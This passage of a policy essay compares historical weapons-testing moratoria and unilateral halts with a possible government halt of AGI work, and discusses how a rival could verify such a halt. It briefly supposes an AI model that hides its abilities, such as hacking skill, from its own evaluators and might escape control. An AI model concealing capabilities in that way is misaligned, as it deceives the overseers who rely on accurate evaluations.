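The number of inspections mattered partly because inspectors would see more than evidence of tests. Eisenhower thought inspection would help open up Soviet society, while the Soviets saw it as a cover for spying. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that was behind in AI could refuse inspection for the same reason even if it had stopped, so a refusal would not prove that it was cheating.

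In March 1961 the Soviets, who had accepted a single administrator for the inspection system, demanded three instead, one from each bloc and one neutral. All three would have to agree on major actions, which would have given Moscow a veto. President John F. Kennedy, who had taken office in January, publicly rejected this proposal, known as the troika.

### What the weapons laboratories did meanwhile

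The moratorium stopped test explosions but not weapons design or production, and the American and Soviet stockpiles kept growing. American laboratories used calculations to learn as much as they could from their 1958 test data. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, wrote to Kennedy in November 1961 that the newest weapons went as far beyond tested designs as was prudent. His letter appears in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

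Officials also disagreed about what counted as a test. At the meeting in December 1959, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to check that bombs were safe by running experiments, some of which would release a little nuclear energy. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, asked whether any such release amounted to weapons testing. Herter was willing to let the experiments go ahead, and Kistiakowsky thought the government could call them experiments. John McCone, the commission's chairman, agreed that they were necessary but opposed running them under the moratorium as then announced, because newspapers would call them weapons tests and give the Soviets a propaganda victory.

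In a statement later that month, Eisenhower promised that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. This wording was broad enough to cover very low-yield experiments without mentioning them. The Russian list leaves a similar gap, so each country could do some nuclear experiments and still say it had held no tests.

The United States let much of its ability to test decay. It dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, and in June 1961 it disbanded the military task force that had run the Pacific tests. Kennedy decided against openly preparing to resume because he thought the government could not keep large preparations secret and the world would take them as a decision to test. Jacobson and Stein wrote in 1966 that the United States had made no preparations for weapons tests, although it had readied some tunnels in Nevada for research on seismology and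 peaceful uses of nuclear explosions.

Ogle, who had access to classified records, shows that this was not quite true. In May and June 1961, officials arranged for work on tunnels and test holes that the weapons laboratories wanted, and charged some of it to the seismic research program. General Austin Betts of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. That summer, American diplomats offered to let Soviet or neutral experts look for test preparations at American sites if the Soviets allowed the same. The Soviets called the idea impractical. If they had accepted, the inspectors might have struggled to tell whether a tunnel was for seismic research or for a weapons test.

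Soviet preparations went much further. By the American estimate, the designers had worked hard throughout the moratorium. The government had also kept the enormous casing of a bomb it had abandoned in the 1950s. The designers used that casing and newer design principles to build the largest bomb in history in about four months (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*).

### How the moratorium collapsed

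France, which had never joined the moratorium, held its first nuclear test in February 1960 and two more that year. This gave the Soviets a grievance, since a member of the Western alliance was developing weapons while their own testing was suspended. On May 1 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The incident led to the collapse of the Paris summit later that month, where leaders might have settled the last disputes about the test ban.

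When talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviets introduced the troika and accused the West of stalling so that France could test. France tested again on April 25, and the chief Soviet negotiator warned that more French tests might force his country to resume testing. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June but made no progress. Khrushchev would drop the troika only if the test ban became part of talks on complete disarmament, which Kennedy expected to drag on for years.

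Kennedy faced pressure at home to resume testing but held off. When the Panofsky panel reported in early August, he asked its members whether they would resume underground testing if the Soviets were not cheating and would respond by testing in the atmosphere. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said no, because the Soviets could overtake the United States if it tested only underground.

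By then Khrushchev had already decided to resume testing. On July 10 he told Soviet weapons scientists that it would start again in the fall. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians. At the end of the month, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists were pressing him to test a 100-megaton bomb and that he had so far held off the decision. In mid-August, East Germany closed most of the crossings between East and West Berlin.

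On August 28, American negotiators in Geneva made a new offer, and the Soviets broadcast a warning for aircraft to avoid part of Siberia. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It blamed the Western military buildup, the crisis over Germany and the French tests, and claimed that the United States was about to test underground. Khrushchev had said in June that his country would resume as soon as the Americans did, but the Soviets tested first, on September 1.

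Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on September 3 by proposing an immediate ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection. They did not expect Khrushchev to accept, and he refused on September 9. Kennedy had already ordered underground tests, and the first took place on September 15. The United States was not ready for a major series of tests and did not test in the atmosphere until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement.

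Sources differ on how many tests the Soviet Union conducted in 1961. The JFK Library gives 31 over three months, while the foreword to Ogle's history gives 45 in 65 days. In November 1961 an American intelligence official thought the government could publicly say "almost fifty". The best figure is 59, from the Arms Control Association, whose total of 715 Soviet tests matches the official Russian list. The lower figures probably count only the tests the United States had detected or chosen to announce at the time.

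| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

The bombs were also much bigger. On October 30, 1961, the Soviets exploded Tsar Bomba at about 50 megatons, half its full design strength. NRDC estimates that Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 released 77 percent of the energy of all Soviet tests through 1990.

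### Why Khrushchev resumed

Khrushchev said, both to McCloy and in his memoirs, that pressure from scientists and the military led him to resume testing. This was partly true, since several designers were eager to build very large bombs. But at the July meeting he told the scientists his plan and silenced Sakharov, the one who objected. Blaming his advisers also let him present himself to McCloy as a moderate.

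Wellerstein considers the Berlin crisis the real cause. Khrushchev wanted to look tough and thought Kennedy was weak. He was also at a military disadvantage, because the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any missiles that could reach the United States, which had many times more nuclear weapons. The White House (1961) called Berlin a pretext and accused the Soviets of abandoning serious negotiations so that they could test.

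The timing of the preparations supports part of each account. Jacobson and Stein report expert estimates that the series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer, so work could have begun soon after the Paris summit failed. American intelligence thought the logistics began in the spring of 1961 and the heavy Arctic buildup in July. A Russian account in PRoAtom puts the final decision in July. The Soviets therefore seem to have begun preparing before they made the final decision. Berlin may explain why Khrushchev resumed testing that summer, but earlier preparations probably gave him the option, and the Soviets might have made them anyway because they were behind.

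Khrushchev had less to lose by resuming tests because the stalled talks were unlikely to produce a treaty. But the Soviets had done much of the stalling themselves, and by March 1961 they were probably already preparing to test. The troika proposal may have been a sign that Moscow had lost interest in a treaty, and it was probably not an independent reason for the collapse.

The lack of verification explains the moratorium's collapse less well than it first appears to. The Soviets announced that they were resuming tests and then did so. Neither cheating nor a response to a false alarm ended the moratorium. Inspectors looking for explosions would have found none before September 1, and the draft treaties did not prohibit preparations.

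American officials soon saw this as the main problem. Seaborg told colleagues in November that he would accept a freeze on weapons technology at its current level, but neither he nor they could think of anything to add to the draft treaty that would stop the Soviets from preparing another test series during its first years. One official suggested that the United States make its own preparations, but Seaborg thought this was not feasible. By early 1962, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, Kennedy was demanding inspections for test preparations as well as for tests.

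An AI halt would have the same weakness if its checks covered only large training runs. A rival could prepare without breaking the limit, then announce its withdrawal and start a much larger run the next day. Even if the checks worked as intended, they would give the halting government no useful warning.

### Whether the United States lost ground

While the moratorium lasted, both sides gave up the same kind of experiment, so the United States did not clearly lose ground by keeping to it. Its losses came mainly when the moratorium ended. The Soviets had a full series ready, while the Americans managed only 10 tests in 1961, all underground. In one case it took almost two months of digging to recover an adequate sample for analysis. The foreword to Ogle's history describes the restart as "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

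The Soviets made real technical gains. Seaborg told the November meeting that they seemed to have caught up in some aspects of hydrogen bomb technology and might have moved ahead in others. A week later he warned Kennedy that their advances could lead to "drastic, and possibly decisive" changes in the balance unless the United States also made progress. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "Spell this out" beside that warning and "not impressive" beside an argument about smaller battlefield weapons.

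Bundy had reason to be skeptical, because Seaborg's letter was his argument for at least 27 atmospheric tests, chosen from proposals by the weapons laboratories and the Defense Department. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the United States did not have to match the Soviets in every technology as long as it had what it needed for its security. By that standard, there is little evidence of a serious loss. The country had begun with a large lead in weapons, and it held more tests than the Soviet Union in 1962.

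Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, observed that the United States had been willing to end testing because it believed it was far ahead. Formal models of AI races would predict this, since a leader can stop more easily than a laggard. It also suggests that the laggard is more likely to break a mutual halt. The United States could have reduced the damage by staying ready to test, but that would have made it look as if it was planning to resume.

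### A halt without a safety gate

The moratorium is weak evidence about how a government would behave if it stopped alone. Both superpowers had stopped, so Eisenhower and Kennedy never had to hold back American tests through months of Soviet testing. When the Soviets resumed, Kennedy ordered new tests within a week. His decision does not show what he would have done if American tests had been dangerous enough to justify stopping whatever the Soviets did.

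The moratorium differed from a halt at an AI safety gate. Governments stopped testing because of fallout and diplomacy, not because anyone had found that the next bomb might escape its owner's control, and the laboratories had no flaw to repair before they could resume. A government that had halted because it feared its own AI would still have that fear after its rival restarted, so it might stay stopped longer than Kennedy did. But it might also have to halt just when its program seemed closest to success.

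Nuclear tests were also easier to observe than AI training. The United States detected the Soviet atmospheric tests soon after they began, and it still had a large arsenal to deter an attack while it prepared its response. A secret training run might produce no comparable signal. If the resulting system quickly gave its owner a decisive advantage, the other side could lose its chance to respond before it knew the halt was over. A mutual AI halt could therefore need better monitoring than the nuclear powers ever agreed on.

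### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement, but they still could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set aside the question of underground tests and took 12 days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Each country could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty required no inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. France and China refused to sign.

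The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, and with it most of the fallout that had caused the public outcry. It did much less to slow weapons development, because the laboratories moved their work underground. In 1964, the first full year under the treaty, the United States carried out 45 tests, more than in any year before 1958. It also adopted a policy of staying ready to resume the kinds of tests the treaty banned.

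## Other states that stopped while a rival carried on

Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and held off for about 19 months while the United States kept testing. In the moratorium of 1958–61, by contrast, both superpowers had stopped. The United States has also stopped unilaterally. It gave up biological weapons in 1969, and it stopped nuclear tests in 1992 while China, and later France, continued theirs.

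### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than five months when he announced the halt to nuclear testing. It began on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Gorbachev wanted to revive stalled arms talks and improve relations with Washington. Soviet planners also thought that limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons, which mattered because President Ronald Reagan was pursuing a missile defense system, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

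The Soviet Union could stop testing with little loss because it was near the end of a round of nuclear modernization, while the United States was in the middle of one. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would keep America from catching up. Other officials remembered that Khrushchev had resumed testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again", according to Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan about the offer only a day before announcing it publicly, which made it look like propaganda. Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, but the United States continued testing.

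Gorbachev kept extending the halt anyway, in January 1986 to the end of March and then until the next American test. The United States tested on April 10, and the Soviet government announced the next day that it was no longer bound. But after the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. In August he extended it again, to January 1, 1987. A State Department spokesman replied that a moratorium was not "in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The halt lasted ten months beyond the American test that Gorbachev had said would end it.

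During the halt he also let American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The US government had no part in the arrangement, which NRDC, an American environmental group, signed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. By July, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1986). The scientists eventually ran three stations around the site, according to a US research grant record on Grantome. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with showing that each country could check the other's underground tests, and with getting official talks moving.

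The stations could support the Soviet claim to have stopped testing, but better evidence of the halt could not resolve Washington's main objection, which was that it wanted to keep testing. Reagan had concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

On December 8, 1986, the Soviet defense minister, the foreign minister, the head of the KGB and four others sent the party leadership a secret paper proposing to end the country's unilateral halt to nuclear testing (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They counted 23 American tests during the halt and wrote that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security", but they did not name any weapon that the halt had delayed. To keep the political benefit, they proposed to resume only after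 the first American test of 1987, to test no more often than before, and to stop again whenever the United States did. They chose a day late in the week for the announcement because Western news media covered world events most fully at weekends.

The Soviet government followed the plan. In the public statement on December 18, it counted 24 American tests and said it could not show restraint "indefinitely", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

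The halt also created a political problem for Gorbachev at home. He twice went on television to reassure citizens who had written in alarm about stopping while the Americans tested, according to an American analysis in the Reagan Library. He gained a better image abroad and some progress in the talks. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each side visited the other's test site and helped measure an explosion there. Two older treaties limiting the size of underground explosions entered into force in 1990. Relations were already improving when the halt began, so it is hard to know how much of this the halt caused.

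The Soviet halt lasted 19 months, longer than the 12-month pause in Gan's simulations of an AI race. But the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which worked as well at the end of the halt as at the beginning.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological work to defenses such as vaccines. He made no agreement with the Soviet Union first. American forces had tested the weapons extensively on land and at sea, and the army believed it could mount a large-scale attack with them. But Nixon's science advisers had concluded that germs acted slowly, had unpredictable effects and kept poorly in storage. Bidgood and Revill report that the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The country had a far more reliable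 deterrent in its nuclear weapons, and Nixon kept its chemical weapons.

Stopping also had political advantages. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism at home and abroad, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a policy review. Officials also worried that poorer countries could acquire biological weapons fairly easily. The United States hardly needed these weapons, and giving them up could help discredit them and keep them from states that might want them more.

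The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks and converting its facilities in 1971, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the converted sites. The Soviet Union had by then agreed to negotiate a separate ban on biological weapons, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program into the largest in history. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

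American openness seems to have done little to convince the Soviet military that the United States had stopped. A senior Russian scholar later told Western historians that the military would not have believed it, whatever proof the Americans offered. Some Russian scholars still maintain that the American program continued. Defensive research made the suspicion easier to hold, because it uses many of the same organisms and methods as weapons research. A rival would have similar doubts about an AI project that stopped training but continued safety research.

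The United States did not learn the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons program until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. By then it had gone almost two decades without such weapons while its rival secretly built them, yet it still did not restart its own program. It would probably have reacted differently if it had thought these weapons could decide a war.

### The American test halt since 1992

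The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992. Gorbachev had announced a new one-year Soviet halt in October 1991, and Yeltsin extended it. This prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose an American halt. President George H. W. Bush objected to the testing provision, but it was part of a larger spending bill, which he signed into law on October 2, 1992.

China kept testing nuclear weapons after the United States stopped. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the American halt and said he would order preparations to resume testing if another country tested. China tested that October, and Clinton ordered the preparations but never held a test. China tested six more times, partly to develop smaller warheads, before it stopped in July 1996. France had begun its own halt in 1992, but it resumed testing in September 1995 and held six tests in five months.

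Clinton's restraint is less impressive because Russia, the only country with a comparable arsenal, had also stopped. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, so a few more Chinese tests could not erase its advantage in data. The United States also replaced testing with computer simulations and experiments too small to start a nuclear chain reaction. All five countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it never entered into force, partly because the United States did not ratify it.

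The halt is now in doubt. In the fall of 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that people disagreed about whether he meant explosions or missile launches. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from international monitoring stations are inconclusive. As in 1961, the suspicion is hard to disprove.

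In October 2026 the US mission to the UN called the norm against nuclear testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026), but the United States had still not tested. Kimball told a Russian forum in September that the administration had taken no active steps toward an explosive test that year, though he believed it was exploring its options (Arms Control Association, 2026). Later that month, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

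The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The testing halt now helps preserve the American lead because every major nuclear power observes it, at least publicly. A state that halted AI work alone would see its lead shrink as rivals carried on.

### Satellites and missiles

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites. Such tests leave debris in orbit, which particularly endangers the United States because it has the most satellites. It has given up very little by keeping the pledge, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite and did not have to give up the means. The UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022, but Russia and China responded negatively and had not joined by early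 2026.

Russia offers a more doubtful case. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving the treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, Russia promised not to deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States had accused Russia of breaking the treaty with one such missile, so the promise persuaded few people in Washington. The Americans developed and tested their own missiles and deployed some temporarily, and Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, but he acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to build more missiles. A state with a lagging AI program could likewise describe a shortage of chips as restraint.

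| Halt | Why the state stopped | What the rival did | How it ended | Cost to the state that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | To revive arms talks and constrain American weapons | The United States tested 24 times by Moscow's count | The Soviet Union resumed after 19 months | Delayed tests and alarm at home |
| US biological weapons, since 1969 | Low military value and political pressure | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program | Still in force | A weapon it hardly needed |
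| US nuclear tests, since 1992 | The Cold War had ended and Congress wanted a halt | China tested seven times and France six, then both stopped | Still in force, but in doubt | New test data, partly replaced by simulation |
| Russian intermediate-range missiles, 2019–25 | To discourage American deployments | The United States developed missiles and deployed some temporarily | Russia withdrew after six and a half years | Unclear, since it may have had few to deploy |
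| US destructive anti-satellite tests, since 2022 | To limit debris and set a norm | Russia and China declined to join | Still in force | Very little |

### Whether states stop only what they can spare

Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided steps are more viable once the development or production of a weapon has leveled off, though they warn that three cases cannot establish a general rule. In one of those cases, in September 1991, when both superpowers had largely finished modernizing, Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for Moscow. Gorbachev reciprocated about a week later with cuts of his own.

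A related hypothesis is that a one-sided halt lasts when the state already has enough of a capability or does not value it much. The three American halts fit this hypothesis, because the United States had little use for biological weapons and already had enough test data and enough proof that it could destroy a satellite.

The Soviet moratorium fits less well, because the Soviet Union also had plenty of weapons and had nearly finished modernizing, yet it resumed testing after 19 months. Its leaders feared that American tests would produce new kinds of weapons. In their December 1986 statement they mentioned X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, which the United States hoped to use against missiles. If those had worked, the Soviet arsenal would have become less effective even with all its warheads intact. China's tests in the 1990s posed no such threat to American missiles. For a halt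 to last, therefore, what a state already has must remain effective while its rival advances.

A government's view of what is enough can also change faster than its weapons do. Less than seven years after Reagan decided that the United States could not stop testing nuclear weapons, it stopped, although it still relied on them. The main change was in the rivalry. A president might find it easier to order an AI halt after a thaw with China, even if the US lead had not grown.

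AGI would have trouble meeting the condition. A government that did not value AGI would not fund a state project to build it. The project could decide that its current models were good enough, but a stronger Chinese model might find flaws in the networks those models defended, much as the Soviets feared lasers that could shoot down their missiles. The best candidate for "enough" may be nuclear forces rather than AI. If American leaders were confident that no Chinese system could disable those forces, they could fall behind for some months without fearing for the country's survival, but many supporters of a state AGI project doubt that the forces would be safe.

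Biological weapons suggest another way to meet the condition. Nixon justified renouncing them partly by the "unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of germ warfare. A model that hides its abilities from its own evaluators is also a poor weapon, and a government might give up that model without giving up on AGI. But Nixon's advisers saw these faults as inherent in germs, and they had nuclear weapons to use instead. AI engineers would probably call the model's fault repairable, and the project would have no substitute. A halt of a few months for repairs would therefore be easier to justify than a longer one.

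States rarely stop work on what they think is decisive, so a list of halts mostly contains things governments could do without. It is also easy to reason in a circle by assuming that a state placed little value on a weapon because it gave the weapon up. The biological weapons case is the strongest on this point because officials recorded their low opinion of the weapons before Nixon decided to give them up.

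The comparison should also include refusals to stop, such as the American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash program to build the weapon. Some of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. President Harry Truman feared that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to proceed. His choice is closer to the one a president would face at a safety gate than any halt in the table, because he believed that the weapon could be decisive and that the rival would not wait. However, the scientists objected on moral and strategic grounds, and they had no test result showing that the bomb might escape American control.

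## Showing a rival that a classified program has stopped

After Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985, American seismologists could put instruments near the Soviet test site and listen for explosions. Seismometers can't detect an AI training run. If a safety gate stopped a classified AGI project before the two governments had agreed on inspections, the government that halted could persuade its rival only through its own actions and disclosures.

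### Why inactivity is hard to prove

A halted program looks much like one that continues in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. Chinese analysts who saw activity stop at an American AI site would have similar grounds for suspicion.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One way would be to guarantee that its AI systems could not or would not help make such threats, but a rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about are safe in this sense and that the United States has no others. A halt raises the same doubt about unknown systems. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret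 data centers might require fairly invasive tracking of computing power across the country. Beijing might also not distinguish the project from private companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If companies kept training during a government halt, Beijing might think the project had moved to them.

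The rival would also have to guess why the project had stopped. A project that had run out of chips or money would start again as soon as more arrived. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten it, partly because the rival can't be sure what motivates a cooperative act.

The failed test would be the best evidence of motive, because a government that has caught its own model deceiving its evaluators has a selfish reason to stop. But it could also reveal how advanced the program is. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes military abilities that may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but after a spy ring revealed this, it needed years to recover part of the ability. China would learn roughly how good a model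 was at hacking from a report that the model had hidden this skill. The report could also alarm China into speeding up its own program or considering an attack on the site. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists both concealing AGI facilities and reassuring rivals through openness as ways to avert such attacks. But a project that had concealed its sites for protection would have to reveal some of them to show that they were idle.

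### What a rival can observe unaided

A rival could combine several kinds of evidence without any help from the halting government, but each leaves a gap.

| What the rival watches | What it can learn | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Chips underground or in an ordinary commercial data center |
| Heat and power use | Whether a known site is working hard | That a busy site is only serving users or doing safety research |
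| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power the state could have | Training on chips it already owns or that companies bought for it |
| Staff movements | Signs of a wind-down, such as researchers taking other jobs or publishing again | A small team that carries on elsewhere |
| Espionage | Orders, plans and test results, including the reason for the halt | Programs the spy cannot reach, or a source who is passing on false information |

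Power use is probably the most informative signal from a site the rival already knows about, since thousands of chips cannot train a large model without drawing power and giving off heat. A site that has stopped drawing power is almost certainly not training anything. A site that still draws a lot of power is harder to interpret. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the same models can serve civilian and military purposes, which makes another state's intentions hard to discern. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has separate infrastructure that outsiders can observe.

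A government that wants to use its halt for safety research has a problem, because in satellite images its site could look much like one that had never stopped training.

An idle data center also does not rule out training at another site. If it matched the fastest construction so far, a state could build a second data center during a six-month halt. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction, but a much smaller chance of detecting that training had moved to a commercial data center already full of chips.

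Spies could learn more, but only about programs they can reach. Green and Long write that very few American officials routinely see the full range of secret military and intelligence programs. A well-placed agent could honestly report that the project had stopped without knowing about another one.

An idle site is only weak evidence of a halt, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose China thinks a reported halt is as likely to be false as real, and will slow its own work only if it is at least 80 percent sure the halt is real. It then needs evidence that is at least four times as likely to appear in a real halt as in a false one. If the main site would be idle in 90 percent of real halts and 60 percent of false ones, the ratio is only 1.5, and seeing the site idle raises China's confidence from 50 to 60 percent.

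### The four kinds of costly signal

To do better, the halting government needs to do something that a cheating government would find too expensive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts such signals by when the government pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Applied to an AI halt, the four kinds might look like this:

| | The government pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
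|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: it pays a fee to cancel its chip orders | Reducible cost: it hands chips to a neutral country and gets them back if it honors the halt |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: it pays staff and rent every month for an idle site | Tying hands: it suffers a public scandal if someone catches it training |

A government can make a promise to halt more credible by ensuring that it would be penalized for breaking it. The president could announce the halt and promise that the project would restart only after a public vote by its safety board. In Patell and Guest's model, where any breach is open, a government that would gain V from breaking its promise keeps it only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as V. A project that trained in secret would be penalized only if someone found out, so if the chance of discovery is d, the promise holds only if d × m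 is at least V. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain. Yoder argues that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary, so the penalty may also be small.

The government could make a hidden program easier to discover by telling more people about its classified work. Under current rules, the defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some highly classified programs and brief only a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this option for programs derived from AI. Applying the same rule to AGI research would make it harder to hide a second program.

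Sunk costs are poor signals because a cheating government would pay them too. Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state has more to gain from its rival's trust than a restrained one does, so any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. A government that was training in secret would likewise gain more from a rival's slowdown than one that had stopped. Paying a fee to cancel a chip order therefore proves little, though the cancellation itself proves more because it takes away chips that a cheating government would want to use during the halt. But an honest government would also lose by canceling, since it would restart with fewer chips. Yoder sees this as a general obstacle to reassurance, because the signals that would best prove good intentions often harm well-meaning states so much that they don't send them.

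Installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, since a state with a second site could afford to keep the first one idle. But they give the rival something to check every month, and a sudden rise in power use at the idle site would be a warning. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives another example, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. These would reveal more to the rival than an idle site would, but CSET warns that such openness conflicts with security.

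Reducible costs look more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. For a halt, the project would also have to stop using them for remote training. A state could still wait until it got the chips back and then break its promise. Setting a fixed end date for the halt partly solves this, because the chips would be returned when the promise expires. It is harder to decide how many chips would be enough, and how the host country would learn of a secret breach without inspectors.

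Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, but a low one did not raise it. Reducible costs raised it from 3.11 to 4.04 when they were low and to 4.95 when they were high. This suggests that even a modest number of chips held abroad might help. But Quek's participants judged threats, which Yoder considers easier to make credible than promises. Quek also told them exactly what the signal cost, while China would have to estimate it.

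### Stakes that outgrow the penalty, and leaders who change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with any promise about powerful AI. One, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty which looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. If the country no longer needs its trading partners or fears its enemies, it can ignore their anger. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it was dominant and then break its word.

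A promise to stop building AI partly avoids this problem. During the halt, the state has not yet gained the new power, and its rival can still retaliate by restricting trade or speeding up its own program. The government also has its own reason to keep the promise if it believes its next model would be dangerous. But the problem returns if the state can gain a decisive advantage by cheating, because the penalty might no longer matter by the time anyone discovered the secret training. A penalty is therefore more useful early in the race, when six months of secret work would not settle the outcome.

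The other difficulty, the "type shift" problem, is that a restrained government may turn aggressive. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival can start a preventive war and lose c, or trust the promise and lose V_B if the other state betrays it. The rival holds off only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no more than c/V_B. If betrayal would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance.

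China's choice during a halt would usually be between slowing down and racing on, so a mistake would do it less harm than in that model. A six-month promise also leaves less time for a change of leaders than a permanent one. The dates still matter, since a halt from October 2028 to April 2029 would span a presidential election and an inauguration. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help by renewing the assurance as circumstances change. A new president could repeat the promise in the first week.

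### Public announcement, private message or leak

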